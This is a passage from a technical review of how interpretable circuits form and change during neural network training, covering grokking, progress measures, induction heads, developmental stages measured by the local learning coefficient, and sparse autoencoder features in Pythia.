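Candidate 7 gets the maximum because $50 + 70 - 7 = 113$, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency. The table also shows why one frequency isn't enough. At frequency 14, candidate 15 scores 0.998, almost a tie with the right answer, since eight steps around that circle come to 112/113 of a full turn. Frequency 35 puts candidate 15 on the opposite side of its circle and removes the tie. No wrong candidate does better than 2.6, so the correct answer wins comfortably. (The real network does not weight the frequencies equally. It gives 42 and 52 roughly half as much weight again as the others.)

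There is unusually strong evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in all 113 × 113 × 113 scores, and replacing the network's scores with that sum lowered the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$. If the network uses this algorithm, the layer of 512 neurons just before the output should affect the scores only through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss halved when they kept only those ten directions. When they instead removed the ten and kept everything else, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.7 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

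Most individual neurons are also simple in these terms. For 433 of the 512, a formula using waves of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. But a list of the number pairs that most strongly activate such a neuron would probably look arbitrary to a reader who hadn't thought of waves. Readers need the right vocabulary to understand these neurons. This is less often a problem with image classifiers, because people already have words for wheels and dogs.

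### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they measured how much of it was already present in the saved checkpoints. They used two progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change gradually while a mechanism forms.

Both start from the table of scores $s(a,b,c)$ that a checkpoint gives to every candidate $c$ for every pair. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. Let $s_{key}$ be the part made of waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, and $s_0$ the constant part. Then

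$$\text{restricted loss} = \text{loss}(s_0 + s_{key}), \qquad \text{excluded loss} = \text{loss}_{train}(s - s_{key})$$

Restricted loss measures how badly the network does with only the key frequencies, and it falls as the algorithm becomes able to solve the task alone. Excluded loss measures how badly the network does on its training pairs without those frequencies. It is low when the network has memorized the pairs, because memorization barely uses the key frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

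Together the two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Steps | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | low, flat | high, flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

At step 1,400, the network had memorized its training pairs and could do little else. Deleting the five frequencies would have done almost no harm, because the network wasn't using them. It would have been accurate to say that the network had memorized the answers, but nobody could have turned that description into a list of steps.

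At step 5,000, the same accuracy tests would have given much the same results, but the description would have been out of date. The rising excluded loss means that the network was already using trigonometry to answer some of its training questions, or parts of them, although its answers and training loss had not visibly changed. The new circuit also generalized before the full network did. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier than the intact network's test accuracy did, because the memorized material in the intact network still obscured the correct answers on unseen pairs.

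Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed most of what the network had memorized. The embedding and readout weights then concentrated on a handful of frequencies, and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply. Of the three inspectors, the one at step 14,000 would have had the easiest job. Some residue remained even in the fully trained network, since deleting everything outside the key frequencies reduced its loss by 70%.

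This fits the expectation that clean parts appear only once a mechanism is complete. The mechanism was largely in place by step 9,400, and behaviour improved after that, when competing material disappeared. Four more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. Each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between runs. All five runs finished memorizing around step 1,400 but reached the later phases at different times.

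### Why the algorithm replaces the memorized answers

Once a network gets every training question right, it is not obvious why training should change how it does so. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay. The network minimizes

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

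where $\theta$ is the list of all its weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Suppose that two circuits each give the right answer a score of 10, one with a squared weight norm of 50 and the other with 20. The classification loss is the same for both, but the first incurs two and a half times the penalty. Varma and colleagues call the second circuit more efficient. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss by moving weight from the costly circuit to the cheap one, long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

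In their account, grokking requires that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data, that the generalizing circuit be more efficient, and that it be slower to learn. To check that these conditions suffice, they ran a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits and training adjusted only the strength of each. With all three conditions in place, test loss fell after a delay. When the generalizing table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables could strengthen equally fast, there was no delay.

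The theory also predicts that memorization should become less efficient as the training set grows, because a memorizing circuit needs more weight to store each new example, while an addition algorithm handles new examples without extra weight. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that the trigonometric circuit produced nearly all of their output. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, and the others did not.

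Below some critical dataset size, then, memorizing is more efficient than generalizing. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalize if training continued on a small enough subset of the same data. They confirmed this effect, which they called ungrokking. Final test accuracy fell from excellent to near zero as subset size decreased across a narrow range. The strength of the weight decay did not affect final accuracy, as the theory also predicted.

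The last prediction was weaker because the theory only allows the outcome. Near the critical size, the two circuits might end up evenly matched, and accuracy would then rise late to a middling level. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, one of them at 83% accuracy, but Varma and colleagues suspect that many of those runs would have generalized fully with more training.

Ungrokking means that further training, even on a subset of the same data, can undo a mechanism that a researcher verified in an earlier checkpoint.

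Weight decay favours circuits for their efficiency rather than their readability, and in modular addition the efficient solution happens to be one that people can write down. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay.

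### The problem of hindsight

Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. At step 5,000, nobody would have known to look at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and those frequencies would have been wrong for another run.

Nanda and colleagues partly remove the need for hindsight. Because there are only 56 distinct frequencies, an inspector can delete each in turn and record the largest resulting loss, without knowing which frequencies the network will choose. They report that this version of the measure behaves much like the original, though it still assumes that the network will use waves. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come, but whether such measures can give advance warning is a separate question, and the use of hindsight doesn't undermine the finding that the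 circuit grew gradually.

A measure built from the final mechanism will miss anything that training discarded along the way. If the network had relied on some other partial method at step 3,000, restricted loss would have treated it as noise.

### Measures that need no known algorithm

Modular addition has an algebra that mathematicians understood long before anyone trained a network on it, and most tasks have nothing comparable. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tried to follow grokking using only the correct labels. They split the network into an encoder $\phi$, which turns an input into a final hidden vector, and the readout $W$, which turns that vector into scores:

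$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x)$$

For the encoder, they grouped the hidden vectors by correct answer and projected them onto random subspaces of various sizes. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest size at which flat boundaries separate the groups at least half the time. A low value means the encoder keeps different answers well apart. For the readout, they measured how closely the similarities between hidden vectors matched the similarities between labels, on both training and test inputs. A better match on training inputs than on test inputs means updates to the readout favour the training inputs.

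They applied this to modular addition, to the composition of permutations, and to a task in which the answer depends on 3 of 40 input bits. The critical dimension was falling before test accuracy began to rise. Depending on the task and architecture, 20–80% of its total fall on training inputs and 5–50% of its total fall on test inputs came before that point. Meanwhile, the readout was biased towards the training inputs, most strongly between when training accuracy reached 100% and when test accuracy began to rise. This bias was much smaller in versions of the tasks without grokking.

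So the encoder improves slowly while the readout adapts quickly to the training set. This agrees with the hidden progress in the addition network, but the 5% figure is a reason for caution, because in some set-ups almost all of the improvement on unseen inputs came during or after the jump. A low critical dimension shows when the answers are well separated, but not how the network separated them. Chou and colleagues found that transformers and simpler networks reached that separation through different changes in geometry, so networks with similar accuracy curves can use different mechanisms.

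Their measures also showed that an encoder can get worse during a plateau in test accuracy. An earlier study had reported grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after training on only 1,000 images with unusually large initial weights. During the plateau in that set-up, the encoder's critical dimension rose, and linear probes fitted to its hidden vectors became less accurate. With ordinary initial weights and more data, the plateau and the deterioration both disappeared. Flat test accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a network's internal representations are improving or deteriorating.

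Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, propose a simpler quantity for modular tasks. They argue that weight decay spreads the embeddings of the numbers evenly, and they track the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers:

$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1}\lVert \phi(i+1) - \phi(i)\rVert$$

Here $p$ is the modulus and $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of the number $i$. In one-layer transformers with four different moduli, this distance followed the test loss closely, and computing it requires no Fourier transform. In transformers with more layers, however, the distance kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down. Weight decay shrinks embeddings in general, which would reduce the distance even if the network learned nothing useful, so the measure needs a check against that effect.

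Their second claim is that even embeddings are not sufficient, because the network can answer a new question only if it lies close enough to training examples. With a modulus of 97, they withheld a square block of number pairs from training. The best test accuracy was 99% for a block defined by numbers up to 30, and 57% for a block up to 60. A network that had fully learned the trigonometric algorithm should answer any pair, however far from its training examples, so these networks had presumably learned something less general. Nanda and colleagues sampled their training pairs randomly, which may partly explain why their network's algorithm came out so clean.

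Gu and colleagues also produced grokking in a convolutional network, ResNet-18. They built each picture from four smaller ones and used the sum of the four categories as the correct label. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 100 epochs, while test accuracy stayed between 30% and 40% for about 2,800 epochs before rising to 100%. They did not measure how readable the network's units were during training. Doing so would be a good test of whether ResNet-50's early peak in legibility depends on the architecture or on the task.

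### Does anything similar happen in language models?

Language-model pretraining differs from these experiments in almost every relevant respect. The addition network trained on the same few thousand examples 40,000 times and needed only one circuit. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that most language models don't spend a long time training repeatedly on a fixed dataset. Developers also train them to predict the next token but evaluate them on different tasks, so the usual comparison of training and test accuracy is invalid. Different abilities may also generalize at different times, so a single curve for the whole model could hide several transitions.

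Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother curves in language models. Grokking is sharp because there are only two families of circuits, an inefficient one that forms quickly and an efficient one that forms slowly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many kinds of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and speed of formation.

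*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless looks for delayed generalization across pretraining checkpoints. It uses grammatical minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail so that only one is correct. It traces when the model's ability to choose the correct sentence generalizes and how the geometry of its representations changes during that transition. It also criticizes earlier work on large models for testing them only after additional fine-tuning, which leaves unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect.

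Language models also go through abrupt changes during pretraining, but these resemble grokking only loosely. An abrupt change is grokking only if the model first fits its training examples and generalizes much later. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed the field in late 2026, conclude that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining. The phase boundaries at 1,400 and 9,400 steps come from one small network. In large-scale pretraining, too, a mechanism may grow for a long time before any accuracy test detects it.

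### Training past the clean stage

Two papers suggest that it may not be safest to keep training after cleanup. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, trained a modular-addition transformer far beyond the usual stopping point. Average test accuracy fell from 97% in the grokked phase to 68% in the late phase, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. They call this decline anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it occurred without a change in the training data.

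To detect the decline without test data, they shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, which destroys any learned arrangement, and compute the eigenvalues of $\frac{1}{N}W^\top W$, where $N$ is the number of rows. For a matrix of well-behaved random entries, theory puts the upper limit of these eigenvalues close to

$$\lambda_+ = \sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $M$ is the number of columns. An eigenvalue far above this limit, which they call a correlation trap, shows that the matrix contains something abnormal even after shuffling, such as a few extreme weights. The addition network had no traps before or during grokking and an average of about five per matrix in the late phase. Removing a trap often made accuracy worse, though, so traps are better seen as a symptom than as damage that an engineer could simply cut out.

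*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), by the same researchers, describes the decline as a return to chance, which overstates it. Chance is below 1% for modular addition, and in the paper's digit-recognition experiment, accuracy fell to about 50% on a ten-way choice, where chance is 10%. The paper also tested three older progress measures on the digit network, and all three changed during early training, but none clearly identified the later decline. A measure that tracks a mechanism as it forms may therefore miss its later failure.

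The digit network also shows that a feature can become easier to read while performance gets worse. The researchers plotted the input pattern that its first layer responded to most strongly. The pattern looked like noise before grokking and like a smooth ring at peak accuracy. In the late phase, it resembled a handwritten 8, which is easier to name than a ring, but by then the network was storing particular training examples and misclassifying new ones.

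That experiment trained on 1,000 images with initial weights scaled up eightfold, close to the setup that Chou and colleagues found to distort learning. The addition result is therefore the stronger evidence of a late decline. The main digit run also used no weight decay. With a small amount, there were fewer traps and accuracy fell much less. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier workshop version of the work, describes a slight dip followed by a plateau.

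## Induction heads: an abrupt change, then gradual replacement of parts

Researchers have followed the formation of only a few of the many circuits in a language model. The best known is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern that has already appeared in its input. It forms abruptly and very early in pretraining, and people can explain it step by step almost as soon as it exists. Later in training, however, different parts can take over a computation while the model's answers stay the same.

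### Two heads that continue a pattern

An attention head computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's residual stream. Roughly, the query determines what the head searches for, the keys determine what it can find, and the values determine what it copies.

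Suppose a text contains "A B C … A B" and the model has to predict what comes next. The sensible guess is C, and a transformer can reach it with two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of C now also holds the information "the token before this one was B".
2. An induction head, in the later layer, works from the second B. Its query matches any position whose preceding token was B, so it attends to C and raises the score of C as the next token.

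The rule works whatever A, B and C are, even in sequences that never occurred in training. Researchers can therefore test for it by feeding the model a string of random tokens twice and looking for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and raise its score. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't pass this test, because the key at C has to contain information about B, and only an earlier layer can put it there.

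### The change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 transformers through training and compared the growth of these heads with the growth of in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured that ability with a simple score:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

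The score is negative when a model predicts late tokens better than early ones. In models with more than one layer, the gap between early and late loss was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.15 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token, on a geometric average, about 1.16 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. At 0.4 nats, the ratio is about 1.5.

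For the large models, the window took up about 1–2% of training. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump where it briefly fell more steeply than just before or after. Most new abilities affect the loss far too little to show up in it, because the loss averages over many thousands of tokens.

Changes in individual predictions are also consistent with induction heads forming. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

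Two things that happen at the same time may still have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to build. In their "smeared key" design, each head can mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $j$ is the token's position, and training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head. The key at C can now contain information about B without help from an earlier layer. If induction drives in-context learning, this change should let one-layer models learn in context and might let deeper models do so sooner, and both happened.

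Ablations gave the most direct evidence. When the team removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For their largest models, they had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints. They point out that a model might first learn to make its layers work together during the window, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. The one-layer smeared-key result weakens that explanation for small models, since a single attention layer has no other layer to work with, but doesn't rule it out for large ones.

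The Pythia checkpoints have a similar timing problem, since only the one at step 2,000 (about 4.2 billion tokens) falls inside the window.

### Do the parts change as abruptly as the behaviour?

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens inside such a jump by training a two-layer, attention-only transformer on a much simpler task. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the network had to supply. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network had to read the answer from the context rather than memorize it.

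At first the network learned only to guess between the two labels in its input, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%. By then, all eight heads in the second layer had become induction heads to some degree, and one had emerged earliest and was the strongest. Accuracy was about 98% whether the team kept only that head or removed only that head, so the other seven together could almost fully replace it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, so a researcher who removed heads one at a time could have wrongly concluded that most of them did nothing.

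Singh and colleagues explain the jump with a toy model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. A version with single numbers shows how this works. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, the product $abc$ should equal 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ in proportion to

$$(1 - abc)\,bc$$

which is about 0.01. Each quantity learns slowly because the other two are still small, so the loss barely moves for a long time and then drops quickly. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the same expression gives 0.9. Learning is then 90 times faster from the start, and there is no plateau.

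To test whether the induction circuit behaves in the same way, they held some of the network's activations at ideal values throughout training, which they call clamping, and let it learn the rest:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
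| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The jump therefore seems to come from three parts that depend on one another: copying information from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. The network can learn each part smoothly when the other two are in place. The three parts also explained changes in the jump's timing. More kinds of character slowed matching, more labels slowed label copying, and either delayed the jump.

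Clamping shows that none of the three parts has to develop abruptly by itself, but it also changes the training run. In an ordinary run, the three develop together, and each may remain negligible until the others catch up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) supports the general picture with a mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer. It proves that training confines the weights to a 19-dimensional subspace and finds that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length makes it take about four times as long.

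#### Syntax in BERT

An internal change can also be sudden and come before the behaviour it supports. BERT, a masked language model, fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. One may link nouns to their adjectives, and another may link verbs to their objects. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. To measure it, they treated the word a specialized head attends to most as a guess about which words are grammatically related, then checked the guesses against annotated newspaper text.

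In all three of their training runs, the share of correct guesses rose sharply at the start of a steep fall in the loss, around steps 20,000 to 30,000. It then levelled off while the loss continued to fall. The model improved sharply on grammatical minimal pairs only after that. Measures that count only the top-ranked answer can make gradual changes look sudden, but Chen and colleagues report that the transitions remained when they used continuous metrics.

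They then added a term to the loss that either penalized or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The results after 100,000 steps are below. For GLUE, a set of language tasks, they fine-tuned each model before testing it.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Minimal pairs | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
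| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities, but their figures support a weaker claim. Guessing would give 50% on minimal pairs, so the penalized model had still learned a good deal of grammar, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it represented some of this grammar in other ways. The penalty also discourages the model from attending strongly to the words most useful for its predictions, which could hurt its grammar regardless of how its heads are organized.

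The bottom row of the table is surprising given the ResNet-50 results, where suppressing class selectivity from the start slowed learning. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention early in training slightly improved the loss, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that competes with other useful ones, and that delaying it gives the model time to learn the others. The timing mattered a good deal. A model trained with the penalty went through an earlier transition at about step 6,000, apparently to one of these other strategies, and lifting the penalty during that transition gave the worst results.

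The reward is the more informative manipulation for studying legibility. It pushed attention toward a pattern that people already have names for, and the model ended up with a much higher loss and was no better at grammar.

#### Recall circuits that form on a plateau

A circuit can also grow while the behaviour it supports shows no improvement. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, which the biographies stated in varied wording and random order. They tested the model on each person using wordings it had not seen for that person, so memorizing sentences would not help.

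The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed flat at the best level possible without information about individuals, and accuracy remained near zero. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The model then started to learn where each person was born.

To study what changed during the plateau, they saved the model's attention patterns at various checkpoints and trained new models from scratch using those patterns instead of their own. Patterns from later in the plateau helped new models more, which suggests that attention had been improving during it. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Attention from the attribute's position back to the person's name also increased throughout the plateau. Until the model attends to the name, training on its errors in predicting an attribute mostly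 adjusts how it processes irrelevant words.

However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model was learning which values are common for each kind of attribute, so it attended to words like "native of" and neglected the name. Someone who inspected the model at step 1,000 would have found a real pattern with a clear purpose, but training soon reversed it.

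Attention patterns may not be the only cause of the loss plateau, because Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases in recurrent networks, which pass information along without attention. Some equivalent routing mechanism might explain the plateau there. The patching experiment is still good evidence that a transformer's recall circuit develops before any recall is visible.

### Finding stages without knowing what to look for

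All of these experiments began with an already known mechanism. Researchers can use the local learning coefficient to look for developmental stages without first identifying a mechanism. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

Take a network with weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. They fill some volume $V(\epsilon)$, which shrinks as $\epsilon$ gets smaller. The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how fast:

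$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a second geometric quantity, equal to 1 in simple cases.

Suppose a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and its loss is $x^2 + y^2$. The settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the area and $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is only $x^2$, $y$ can take any value, so the settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the strip's area by only $\sqrt{2}$, and $\lambda$ is ½. A lower coefficient means the weights can vary in more ways without raising the loss much, and in that sense the model is simpler.

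Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead sample weight settings around $w^*$ and see how much worse they perform on average:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours settings with a low loss.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated this number throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which divided training into five stages. Then they searched other measurements for something that changed in each one:

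| Steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| From 17,000 | No significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first, so they could not place them to suit known events. But they matched the stages to changes in the model afterwards, already knowing from earlier work that this kind of model forms induction heads. With enough measurements to choose from, a researcher could probably find something that changes in almost any stretch of early training. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete or that the coefficient causes the changes. Similar stages appeared with other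 random seeds, so the stages are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

Their measurements also show some of the gradual preparation that clamping could only suggest. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from shared directions in the residual stream. They did so before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns revealed the circuit.

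The coefficient is an imperfect measure of a model's quality. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to do linear regression from examples in its input. Late in training, its coefficient fell sharply, which suggests a simpler model. Its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on inputs with unusually large values. The coefficient also poses a technical problem, because the theory defines it only at a local minimum, and a network that is still training is unlikely to be at one.

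In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to single heads in the same kind of model by varying one head's weights and keeping the rest fixed. The heads' curves were similar at first, then separated into groups that matched what the heads did at the end of training: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, induction, or predicting memorized sequences.

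In the second layer, heads with low coefficients followed rules that a person could state briefly, such as induction or closing brackets. Heads with high coefficients had memorized more sequences. The coefficient seems to track how long a full description of a head would have to be, which is as close as it comes to measuring legibility. The evidence covers the heads of one very small architecture, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact numbers.

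Estimating the coefficient on a particular kind of text can reveal differences in what heads do that the label "induction head" leaves out. Two heads correctly given that label ended training with nearly identical coefficients, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. When the team removed that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

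### The same algorithm, carried out by different heads

Wang and colleagues also found a first-layer head whose function changed during training, so an accurate description of it from step 8,500 would have been wrong about the finished model. At step 8,500, removing the head mainly damaged the prediction of one set of short memorized sequences. By the end of training, removing it damaged bracket matching. The head had apparently begun passing information to a second-layer head that closes brackets. The second-layer head relied on this information mostly when brackets were nested.

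Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this kind of change in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. One of their tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Mary". In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the circuit works in three steps:

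1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. Heads called S-inhibition heads use this to steer later attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

The specialized heads appeared at about the same number of tokens in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, for example, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. Some heads later changed function, though performance on the tasks hardly changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in sequences such as days of the week, lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in a different layer acquired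 it.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that alters only the connection between chosen parts, to measure how much each step depended on the type of head that was supposed to carry it out. The scores generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, from the time the circuit formed until the end of training. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

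The general explanation, that name-mover heads copy the name that has occurred only once, was true throughout, but the specific claim that head 6 of layer 4 copies the name was true for less than a tenth of training. An engineer who identified that head at step 10,000 and built a monitor around it would have been tracking the wrong head from about step 14,000 onward, and no change in the model's answers would have revealed the mistake.

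The finding that the algorithm lasts has limits. Tigges and colleagues derived their tests from the finished model, so the tests could miss methods the model used earlier and then discarded, as could the progress measures for modular addition. Their tasks were easy enough for small models, and they expect that results might differ on harder tasks with more possible solutions. Larger models kept more of the same parts from one checkpoint to the next, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" still sometimes changed considerably late in training.

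### When the algorithm changes as well

Induction heads can change more deeply than this. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares them with function vector heads, which compactly represent the task a prompt demonstrates. Given the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; big", a function vector head might represent something like "give the opposite", whereas an induction head can only look for an earlier "big" and copy what followed it.

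A causal test identified function vector heads. It gave the model ten examples with shuffled answers, which hid the task, and replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples in the prompt. In the models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, as long as the main function vector heads were kept. This appears to contradict Olsson and colleagues because they used a different measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap narrowed as models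 grew.

Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is easier to learn and helps the model develop the more powerful function vector mechanism.

An early explanation of these heads goes out of date differently from the explanation of the name mover. The same head may still matter for in-context learning, so an ablation that only confirmed its importance would seem to support the old explanation. A researcher would also have to test what the head computes to check whether that explanation still held.

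In 2023, Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning sometimes emerges and then fades if training continues long enough. This happened in settings where a network can solve the task in more than one way, for example by using the context or by storing the answers in its weights. The label experiment described above was partly a response to that finding, but its labels were random, so the network could solve the task only by using the context. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether induction heads fade when another strategy is available.

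The language models that Olsson and colleagues tracked show no sign of such a collapse, and their score stayed near 0.4 nats until training ended. Olsson and colleagues warn, however, that the mechanism behind a constant score can still change. Predictions at token 50 also improve during training, so keeping the same gap at token 500 becomes harder and may require mechanisms that did not exist when the induction heads first formed.

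## Pythia: when sparse features appear during pretraining

Researchers found induction heads and name movers by looking for particular mechanisms. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can extract tens of thousands of features from a single layer without researchers choosing what to look for. When researchers fitted dictionaries of this kind to the Pythia checkpoints, most of the learned features began to form around step 1,000, within the first 1% of training. Before then, the model mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

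### Why separate dictionaries are hard to compare

Fitting a new SAE at every checkpoint doesn't reliably show when a feature first appears, because two SAEs fitted to the same checkpoint can find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted two SAEs with about 32,000 features each to one layer of the finished Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seed.

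Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs so that partners were as similar as possible on average. They measured similarity by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% were in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

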